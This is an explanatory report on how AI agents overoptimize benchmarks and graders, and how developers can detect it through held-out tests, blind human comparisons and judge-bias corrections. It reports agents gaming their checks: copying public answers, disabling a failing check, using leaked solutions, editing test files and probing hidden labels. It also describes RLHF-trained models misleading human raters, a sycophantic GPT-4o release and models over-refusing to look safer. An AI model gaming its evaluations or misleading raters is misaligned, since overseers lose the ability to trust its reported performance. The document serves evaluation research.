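*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared the public and private scores of 13 coding agents, without training the models further. Each agent had to build a machine-learning program for one of 34 tasks, such as predicting house prices or outlining cell nuclei in images. The agent's workspace contained a public evaluation file with the correct answers. After each round, a scripted user reported the program's score on that file and demanded a higher one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers also scored the program on private examples that the agent couldn't see.

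GPT-5.4 read the agents' code and looked for shortcuts that used the public answers, such as copying them into the output or training on them. It found at least one in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. This is probably an undercount, because in 214 rounds that humans also judged, GPT-5.4 missed 15 cases and raised only two false alarms. Agents that did better on the private examples also tended to exploit the public ones more often.

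On a task of locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public examples and 0.00 on the private ones. On a text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the public answers, but its program scored 0.97 on the private examples, the same as in a run where the instructions forbade copying. Testing on private examples measures how well the finished program works, so it won't always reveal that the agent cheated.

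Follow-up tests with 12 runs per condition suggest that the user's wording strongly affects whether and when the agent takes shortcuts. Under the usual demanding messages, the agent exploited the answers in all 12 runs. When the instructions explicitly forbade this, it did so in one. Politer messages delayed the first shortcut from about round 4 to about round 20.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its own evaluation records that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that clearly would not work as real repairs. In one case, the model disabled a check in the code that was failing because of a bug. Additional tests with other inputs might have rejected such changes.

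### A search across several benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on held-out benchmarks comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 acted as researchers and tried to remove ten bad behaviours from small models, one at a time. These included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page (prompt injection). In each attempt, an agent devised a training recipe, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and built on one another's results.

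The policies were the small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the research agents received no training. Benchmark scores guided the choice between recipes and did not directly reward individual answers, but searching through 150 or more recipes still optimizes against the benchmarks' graders. Fixed rules graded some benchmarks, and language-model judges graded others.

For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the recipe had closed:

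$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap, so $c_b$ is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over all $m$ benchmarks:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_m)^{1/m}$$

If any fraction is zero or negative, the researchers set $G$ to zero.

| Recipe (invented figures) | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
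|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Even | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harmful on C | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |

The ordinary mean ranks the harmful recipe first and the even recipe last. The geometric mean reverses this order and also changes which improvements benefit an agent most. For the one-sided recipe, raising benchmark C from 0.05 to 0.10 would lift the geometric mean from 0.24 to 0.30, while raising A from 0.90 to 0.95 would add less than 0.01.

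The rule can be too strict. In another experiment, the agents worked on ten behaviours at once, and the untrained models already did well on most of them. Failing to improve just one would have reduced the whole score to zero. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean over the behaviours that had improved and multiplied it by the share that had improved. A recipe that fixed one behaviour completely and left the other nine unchanged would score 0.1.

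The geometric mean also can't penalize damage that no benchmark in it measures. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so in some experiments the researchers added a separate check for excessive refusal. When agents optimized only HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the recipes that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

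The researchers' check for lost abilities was less sensitive. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell under the reported recipe for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten recipes passed because the check used only 200 prompts and could rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Although no single drop was conclusive, the fact that all ten scores fell suggests a real loss.

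### What happened with one benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether using several benchmarks mattered. They had one team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, then tried the winning recipe on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (the one optimized) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
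| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The ordinary mean of the first three rows is 20.3%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so the main search would have rejected this recipe. The researchers conclude that the recipe had learned the surface features of one benchmark. The last row complicates that conclusion, because the recipe did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was built for. InjecAgent tests agents that use tools and was the study's official held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A developer who relied on that holdout alone would have approved a recipe that made the model slightly worse at resisting another kind of attack.

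A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, produced clearer results. Three teams each optimized for one benchmark. The median agent's best recipe closed between 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For each winner, one of the three scores rose and two fell.

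In the main experiment, which used several benchmarks per behaviour, the top recipe beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. If each result were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand times. Some holdouts were less demanding than others. The flattery holdout was a new dataset in which a user's question contains a false premise. The power-seeking holdout consisted of some games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing, and the privacy holdout consisted of the questions on one regulation. These last two were closer to new tasks from the same benchmark than to a different benchmark.

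### Validation set or test?

A held-out benchmark is a test only if its score isn't used to choose the recipe being tested. For the result on all ten behaviours, the researchers chose the recipe that scored highest on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, so the held-out score did not influence the choice. For two further checks, on larger models and in open-ended audits, they chose the recipe with the highest held-out score from the top three, so they call the held-out benchmark a validation set for those checks. Some of that recipe's lead on the held-out benchmark could be luck, but the effect should be small with only three candidates.

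The test for the chosen recipes was Petri, an auditing tool. In each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario, talked with the trained model for one, three or five turns, and rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the chosen recipes scored better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

For two behaviours, the researchers also audited recipes from lower in the rankings:

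| Recipe's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. On deception, the winner closed far more of the benchmark gap than the middle recipe did, but its audit score was no better. The bottom recipe had a positive benchmark score, yet it made the model measurably more deceptive in the audit. This pattern resembles overoptimization, but it could also mean that small models can't become much safer, or that improvement continues too slowly to detect with four recipes per behaviour. The researchers did not run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations.

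Petri counted as a held-out test here only because nobody had used it to choose a recipe. In the experiments on ten behaviours at once, the agents optimized the Petri score itself, so it isn't an independent check on those results.

### From the sandbox to a production model

An earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, gives a reason for caution about how far such recipes transfer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that judged which of two chat answers was better, and the researchers scored it against known labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

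$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on the true labels. With a weak model at 60% accuracy, a ceiling of 80%, and the agent's trained model at 75%, the gap recovered is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

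The researchers then took a different recipe, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the sandbox, and tried it in the production training system for Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The experiment doesn't show that the 0.97 recipe would fail. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's own preferences poorly, and they tried only one way of doing it. They also say that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

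### How a holdout wears out

A held-out test gives an unbiased score the first time a developer uses it. If the developer then uses that score to choose between versions, some of the chosen version's apparent advantage will be luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test so many colours of jelly bean for a link to acne that one eventually looks significant.

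Suppose a test has 500 pass-or-fail tasks and every version of a policy has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.0224$$

or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 150 equally good versions will therefore score about 2.65 × 2.24, or 5.9 points, above its true rate. On 500 new tasks, its expected score is 50% again.

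Versions of one policy tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves it, to about 3 points. Adding tasks also reduces it, but slowly. Keeping the inflation below 1 point with 150 independent versions would take about 17,600 tasks, which is impractical if an agent needs an hour for each.

The benchmarks in the August study had about 200 examples on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the winning recipes' scores are biased upwards because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. This matters for their comparison with 28 human researchers, who submitted ideas but could not revise them after seeing scores. Some agents deliberately exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen, Wen and Kirchner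 flagged 39 of 1,601 recipes for cheating, and 26 of those cases involved this kind of resubmission.

Score inflation grows much faster when a developer combines changes that seemed to help. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a prediction competition with yes-or-no answers. A competitor submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The sets kept match the hidden answers slightly better than chance on average, and voting adds up these small advantages.

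| Submissions on 500 questions | Expected score of the best single set | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 56% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% |

The majority vote would be right half the time on new questions. An honest developer can produce a milder version of this effect by trying many small changes and combining those that raise the held-out score.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the same problem with a routine analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random features for each example and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could do better than 50%. An analyst kept features that correlated with the label in both the training set and the holdout, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the reused holdout was more than 63%.

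AI research agents can quickly make a held-out test set unreliable. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions as often as they liked, and say this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained copies of a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also recovered hidden labels by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very low, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

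### Two rules for reusing a holdout

Both remedies work by revealing less about the held-out data. Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 2 points, six versions might produce these results:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the held-out tasks | 50 | 51 | 54 | 55 | 53 | 58 |
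| Score the developer sees | 50 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 58 |

With the Ladder, the developer can't tell that version 4 did slightly better than version 3, so can't exploit the difference. With a 2-point margin, the displayed score can rise at most 50 times, however many versions the developer submits. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions make it about 10 times larger. The bound on the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of a logarithm. For a test with 4,000 examples, going from 150 to 15,000 submissions raises that bound by about 10%.

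Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulation of the majority-vote attack, this version had only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred there, so this test mainly showed that the rule does no harm.

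The Ladder was designed for competitions, and its displayed score never falls. A developer who used it to monitor checkpoints would see when the policy last improved but not when it began to get worse. The Ladder also gives less protection when one competitor holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research agents that share their findings raise the same problem if each has its own Ladder, so the whole team should share one.

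Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout can reveal a decline. For each version, it compares the average scores on the training and held-out data. If they differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out score with noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method stops returning scores.

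Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a version scores 70% in training and 68% on the holdout, the method reports 70%. If a later version scores 80% in training and 66% on the holdout, it reports roughly 66%, so the developer can see that the training gain did not carry over to the holdout. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false 63% result.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than agent benchmarks have. The paper's main theorem would require about 1.4 million held-out examples to keep the error below 10 points over 150 checks, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings and 10,000 examples. For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, it is simpler to keep a second set of tasks that nobody looks at until the final version is chosen.

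### Answers that leak

Keeping a benchmark out of training doesn't help if the agent can find the answers during the test. CAISI used a language model to search its records for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, GPT-5 used solutions posted online to solve challenges three times, and o3 did so once. Agents also found a secret string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software, in which the bug was already fixed.

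These leaks don't depend on what was in the training data, so they can affect a benchmark published after the model. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common. For example, some models edited the test files, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner stored their held-out data under a separate user account that the research agents had no permission to read. They gave the agents only total scores and never named the held-out benchmark in the agents' instructions.

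### The same grader on new tasks

None of these precautions corrects a mistake that the grader makes on every task. Suppose training raises an agent's score by 20 points, of which 3 come from memorised answers, 5 from habits that suit one benchmark's format, 6 from a flaw in the grader, and 6 from better work. New tasks from the same benchmark would show a gain of 17 points. A different benchmark with the same grader would show 12, twice the real improvement. The reusable holdout would not detect the grader's flaw either, because it raises training and held-out scores equally.

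Liu and colleagues' results on Arena-Hard showed that two benchmarks can have the same weakness even if different organisations wrote them. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the Petri audits, and language models also judged some of the benchmarks. If a recipe taught a model to sound honest in a way such judges tend to believe, the model's benchmark and audit scores could all improve.

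Held-out tests can also share flaws with the training data. On Wen and colleagues' mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could score well without using the weak model's labels. Shortcuts of this kind also passed the study's out-of-distribution test, which used questions from a different competition. The researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets, but that helps only if the new data lack the same pattern. Likewise, maintainers rejected patches that had passed their tests because the code quality was poor, and a second coding benchmark that checks only whether programs run correctly would miss that problem too.

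## How should human ratings settle the question?

Automatic graders and benchmarks that share a mistake can agree with one another, so at some point qualified people have to examine the work. OpenAI's guide to graders recommends comparing grader scores with expert evaluations but doesn't specify how many evaluations are needed. A few hundred can be enough to detect a moderate decline in quality.

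### Comparing two checkpoints blind

The most direct test compares an early checkpoint, such as the one with the best held-out score, with the final checkpoint from the same run. The developer gives both the same randomly chosen new tasks. For each task, a qualified person sees the two results in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which, and picks the better one. Unlike the models in METR's maintainer reviews, the two checkpoints differ only in how much training they had.

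Complete blinding is difficult. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled work by people and by several companies' models. The researchers warn that raters may have recognised some models by their style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. An overoptimized checkpoint may have an equally recognisable habit. Spreading the tasks over many raters gives each rater less chance to learn it.

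If a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons favours the final checkpoint, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ near one half, this is 9.8 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 4.9 points for 400. A true decline equal to the margin would still escape detection about half the time. To detect a decline 80% of the time, the true share has to differ from 50% by about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

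| Comparisons | Margin of error | Decline the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | Raters prefer the final checkpoint 36% of the time or less |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 43% or less |
| 784 | ±3.5 points | 45% or less |
| 4,900 | ±1.4 points | 48% or less |

Large declines therefore take few comparisons to detect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts. If doctors preferred it as often, about 25 comparisons would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a small decline can take more expert time than is practical. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour, so 4,900 of them would take more than two years of full-time work.

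Extra ratings are usually more informative on new tasks than on tasks already rated. Suppose two people's ratings of the same pair have a correlation of 0.4. By the variance formula for ensembles, three ratings on each of 100 tasks are then only as informative as single ratings on about 167 tasks, although the same 300 ratings could have covered 300 tasks. The developer still needs second ratings on some tasks, to measure how often raters agree.

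The share of wins also doesn't show how much worse the losing work was. A coding agent could write slightly tidier patches on 60 tasks out of 100 and delete a user's data on another. Raters should therefore record serious faults separately. Even if they find none in 100 outputs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Correcting many automatic grades with a few human ones

A developer may also want to know what share of the final checkpoint's work is acceptable. Human ratings alone give an imprecise answer, and a judge's ratings alone give a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them. People rate a random sample that the judge has also graded, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its score on a much larger set:

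$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of outputs that both the judge and the person have rated, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are their respective verdicts on output $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose a judge passes 72% of 2,000 patches from the final checkpoint. Maintainers and the judge then both rate another 200 patches from the same checkpoint.

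| Invented figures | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 116 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 56 |

The judge passes 140 of the 200 patches (70%) and the maintainers accept 120 (60%), so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any sample sizes, and gives its variance. If $d$ is the share of double-rated outputs on which judge and person disagree, and $b$ is the judge's average error, the variance is

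$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set and $p$ is the judge's pass rate. In the example, $d$ is 0.14 and $b$ is 0.10. The variance is 0.00010 + 0.00065, which gives a margin of 5.4 points. The 200 human ratings alone would have given 60% with a margin of 6.8 points. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so grading another 100,000 patches automatically would only reduce the margin to 5.0 points.

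How much the judge helps depends on its correlation $\rho$ with the human ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human ratings that would be equally informative, for a refined version of the method that gives less weight to a poor judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

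$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human ratings and $N$ is the total number of outputs. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.51, so the 200 ratings are worth about 370. Arawjo recommends, based on simulations, at least 30 human ratings for each version and a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the developer might as well ignore the judge. People must rate a random sample that the developer has not used to tune the judge, because tuning on it would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are.

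The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people, because a small bias towards one version can outweigh a real difference. Arawjo illustrates this with invented data on an assistant whose developer tells it to write more plainly. The new version is truly better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but its writing is also shorter, and the judge favours longer writing. On 60 items, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower, even though its agreement with people is 0.83 on a standard measure, which most researchers would consider good.

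### Ratings of old outputs don't transfer

Measuring the judge's error on an early checkpoint and using the same correction for later ones can save money, but it can also produce a large error, because training increases the kinds of output that the judge overrates.

| Invented figures | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 75% |
| Judge's true excess | 5 points | 25 points |
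| Estimate using the early correction for both | 55% | 70% |
| Estimate using each checkpoint's own correction | 55% | 50% |

The old correction shows a gain of 15 points where there was a loss of 5.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real reversal of this kind between two models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at distinguishing Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Correcting each model's score with ratings of its own answers got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

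Fiedler compared two different models and trained neither, so applying the result to checkpoints is an inference. If anything, the danger should be greater in training, which directly rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes. The sample that humans rate should therefore come from the checkpoint the developer is considering releasing, and from recent tasks.

### How much do experts agree?

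All of this treats the human verdict as correct, but experts often disagree. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had merged. GDPval measures disagreement across a much wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and take a professional seven hours on average. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the rater preferred the model, 0 if the rater preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two verdicts as

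$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as within 5% of human agreement. The gap is larger relative to chance, since two raters flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. The experts exceeded that level by about 21 points and the grader by about 16. The grader also agreed less well with experts on the work of strong OpenAI models, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably. They recommend keeping expert comparison as the main method.

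The grader would also add little to a sample of human ratings. If we ignore ties and assume preferences split evenly, 65.7% agreement corresponds to a $\rho^2$ of about 0.10, which is below Arawjo's minimum. By the formula above, using the grader on 2,000 comparisons would make 100 expert ratings about as informative as 110 without it.

Disagreement between experts makes a decline harder to detect. If every comparison has a right answer and experts err independently, the 70.8% agreement in GDPval means each expert is right about 82% of the time. If the final checkpoint is truly worse on 60% of tasks, experts would prefer the early checkpoint on only about 56%, and detecting the decline would take 2.4 times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. This calculation is only a rough guide, because some of the disagreement in GDPval is probably a matter of taste.

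Non-expert raters may be no better than the automatic grader they are supposed to check. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND compared automatic graders with a small pilot group of non-experts. Their best grader, which used a single rubric, was about as accurate as the non-experts, and sometimes more accurate, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They advise developers to validate graders against experts in the relevant field.

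### When training misleads people too

Raters can also share the training grader's errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training against a learned reward model made wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built from human ratings. The trained models had 7 billion parameters and wrote single answers.

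In the reading task, the policy saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came either from a model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments or from a general model trained on public chatbot preference data. In the programming task, the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, which the researchers used to imitate how people check programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know which version of the policy had produced each answer or program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

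| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. In programming, its code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults people look for first. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

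Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up may have produced much of the effect. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never received the passages. In programming, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. According to the critique, the original authors said they limited the information deliberately to imitate realistic human evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention this.

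Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer policy and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they went back to the short passages, the newer policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall. They did not repeat the human ratings, the programming experiment or the experiment with the task-specific reward model.

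The original ratings still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training has this effect. In the reading task, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the grader couldn't recognise it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound right. A developer can create similar conditions for an agent by giving the judge only the agent's final report.

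### A release that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

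Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

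The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training reward came from the same kind of rating. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

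OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' qualitative judgments, even when user trials look good. We don't know how often such testers raise false alarms, so the episode doesn't show that a few uneasy experts should always overrule thousands of users. But the testers' doubts were a reason to run a blind comparison in which experts looked specifically at tone and honesty. A hundred ratings would probably have been enough to detect a change that became obvious within two days.

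### Giving raters a better chance

A developer can improve human ratings in several ways, and Wen and colleagues' study suggests that the most obvious one, giving raters more time, would help. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed, and the raters' verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so people could do the task under better conditions. The study did not test raters of different ability, so it can't show how much experts would have helped.

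Tools help if they expose faults that the rater would not otherwise see. The students could run the programs and write their own tests, but some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. One passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. A maintainer who starts with the results of a large hidden test suite can spend their time on design and readability instead.

For agents, raters also need the record of what the agent did. Zheng and Hsu (2026, *Grading the Grader*) reviewed an agent's work on 153 data-analysis tasks. Verdicts based on excerpts of at most 100 characters matched verdicts based on the full record on 136 tasks (89%). Excerpts can therefore save time, but they were less reliable for confirming right answers than wrong ones. The tasks were also easy to grade because each had a single correct number, whereas nobody can judge the design of a large patch from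 100 characters. One person, who could see the automatic grades, did all the reviewing.

Later outcomes are the hardest evidence for a policy to fake. A project can count how many of an agent's patches it reverted within three months, and a purchasing manager eventually learns whether the supplier an agent recommended delivered on time. These outcomes arrive slowly and depend on much besides the agent's work, so they are better for auditing past releases than for choosing which checkpoint to release. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight to reduce the problems of training on immediate human feedback.

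### A worked protocol for a coding agent

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent for 600 steps, saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, and plans from the start to compare the step 300 checkpoint with the final one. All numbers in this protocol are illustrative.

1. **Training ensemble.** A patch earns a reward only if it passes tests that the agent can't read. Its reward is then the lower of two judges' rubric scores. One judge inspects the code and the other inspects the record of the agent's actions.
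2. **Held-out panel.** At each checkpoint, three judges from other developers grade patches for the same 300 tasks. They can inspect the whole project but don't see the training rubric.
3. **Held-out benchmark.** The developer tests the checkpoints from steps 300 and 600 once on 500 tasks from projects that do not appear in training.
4. **Human audit.** Maintainers compare the two checkpoints' patches on 400 new tasks without knowing which is which. They also record whether they would merge each patch, the main reason for their choice, and any serious fault. A second maintainer rates 60 of the pairs again. At half an hour for each rating, the audit takes 230 hours.

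The developer decides in advance to release step 600 only if maintainers prefer it by more than the 4.9-point margin of error. The developer can also use the maintainers' merge decisions to correct the panel's pass rate for each checkpoint, which matters because a checkpoint can win most comparisons and still produce too many patches that nobody would merge.

| Pattern (changes from step 300 to step 600) | Training score | Panel | Held-out benchmark | Maintainers prefer step 600 | Decision |
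|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything improves | +10 | +6 | +5 | 58% | Release step 600 |
| Panel and maintainers see a decline | +10 | −5 | 0 | 41% | Return to step 300 and repair the training graders |
| Only maintainers see a decline | +10 | +6 | +4 | 42% | Reject step 600 and stop relying on the panel |
| Maintainers are evenly split | +10 | +3 | +1 | 51% | Keep step 300 and stop this run |

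When every measure improves, the developer has good evidence for releasing step 600 but not for training to step 1,200 without another audit. Maintainers still preferred the older patch on 42% of tasks, and their reasons may show what to work on next. Any serious fault they recorded could block the release.

If the panel's scores and the maintainers' ratings both fall, the later training was overoptimization and the panel detected it. The developer can read the patches that passed the training judges but failed the panel, add checks for their faults, and resume training from step 300. The developer can reasonably use the panel's score to decide when to stop the next run, but should repeat the human audit on a smaller scale because the policy will have changed.

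If only the maintainers see a decline, the automatic graders share a mistake. Perhaps the patches have become longer and full of unnecessary safety checks, which every judge scores highly and which don't cause the benchmark's tests to fail. The developer can write a criterion against this, check whether the judges apply it correctly to half of the audited pairs, and then confirm the result on the other half. The developer also can't assume that step 300 is the best checkpoint, because the decline may have begun earlier. Another 100 comparisons between step 300 and step 100, on new tasks, would usually reveal a large decline between those steps.

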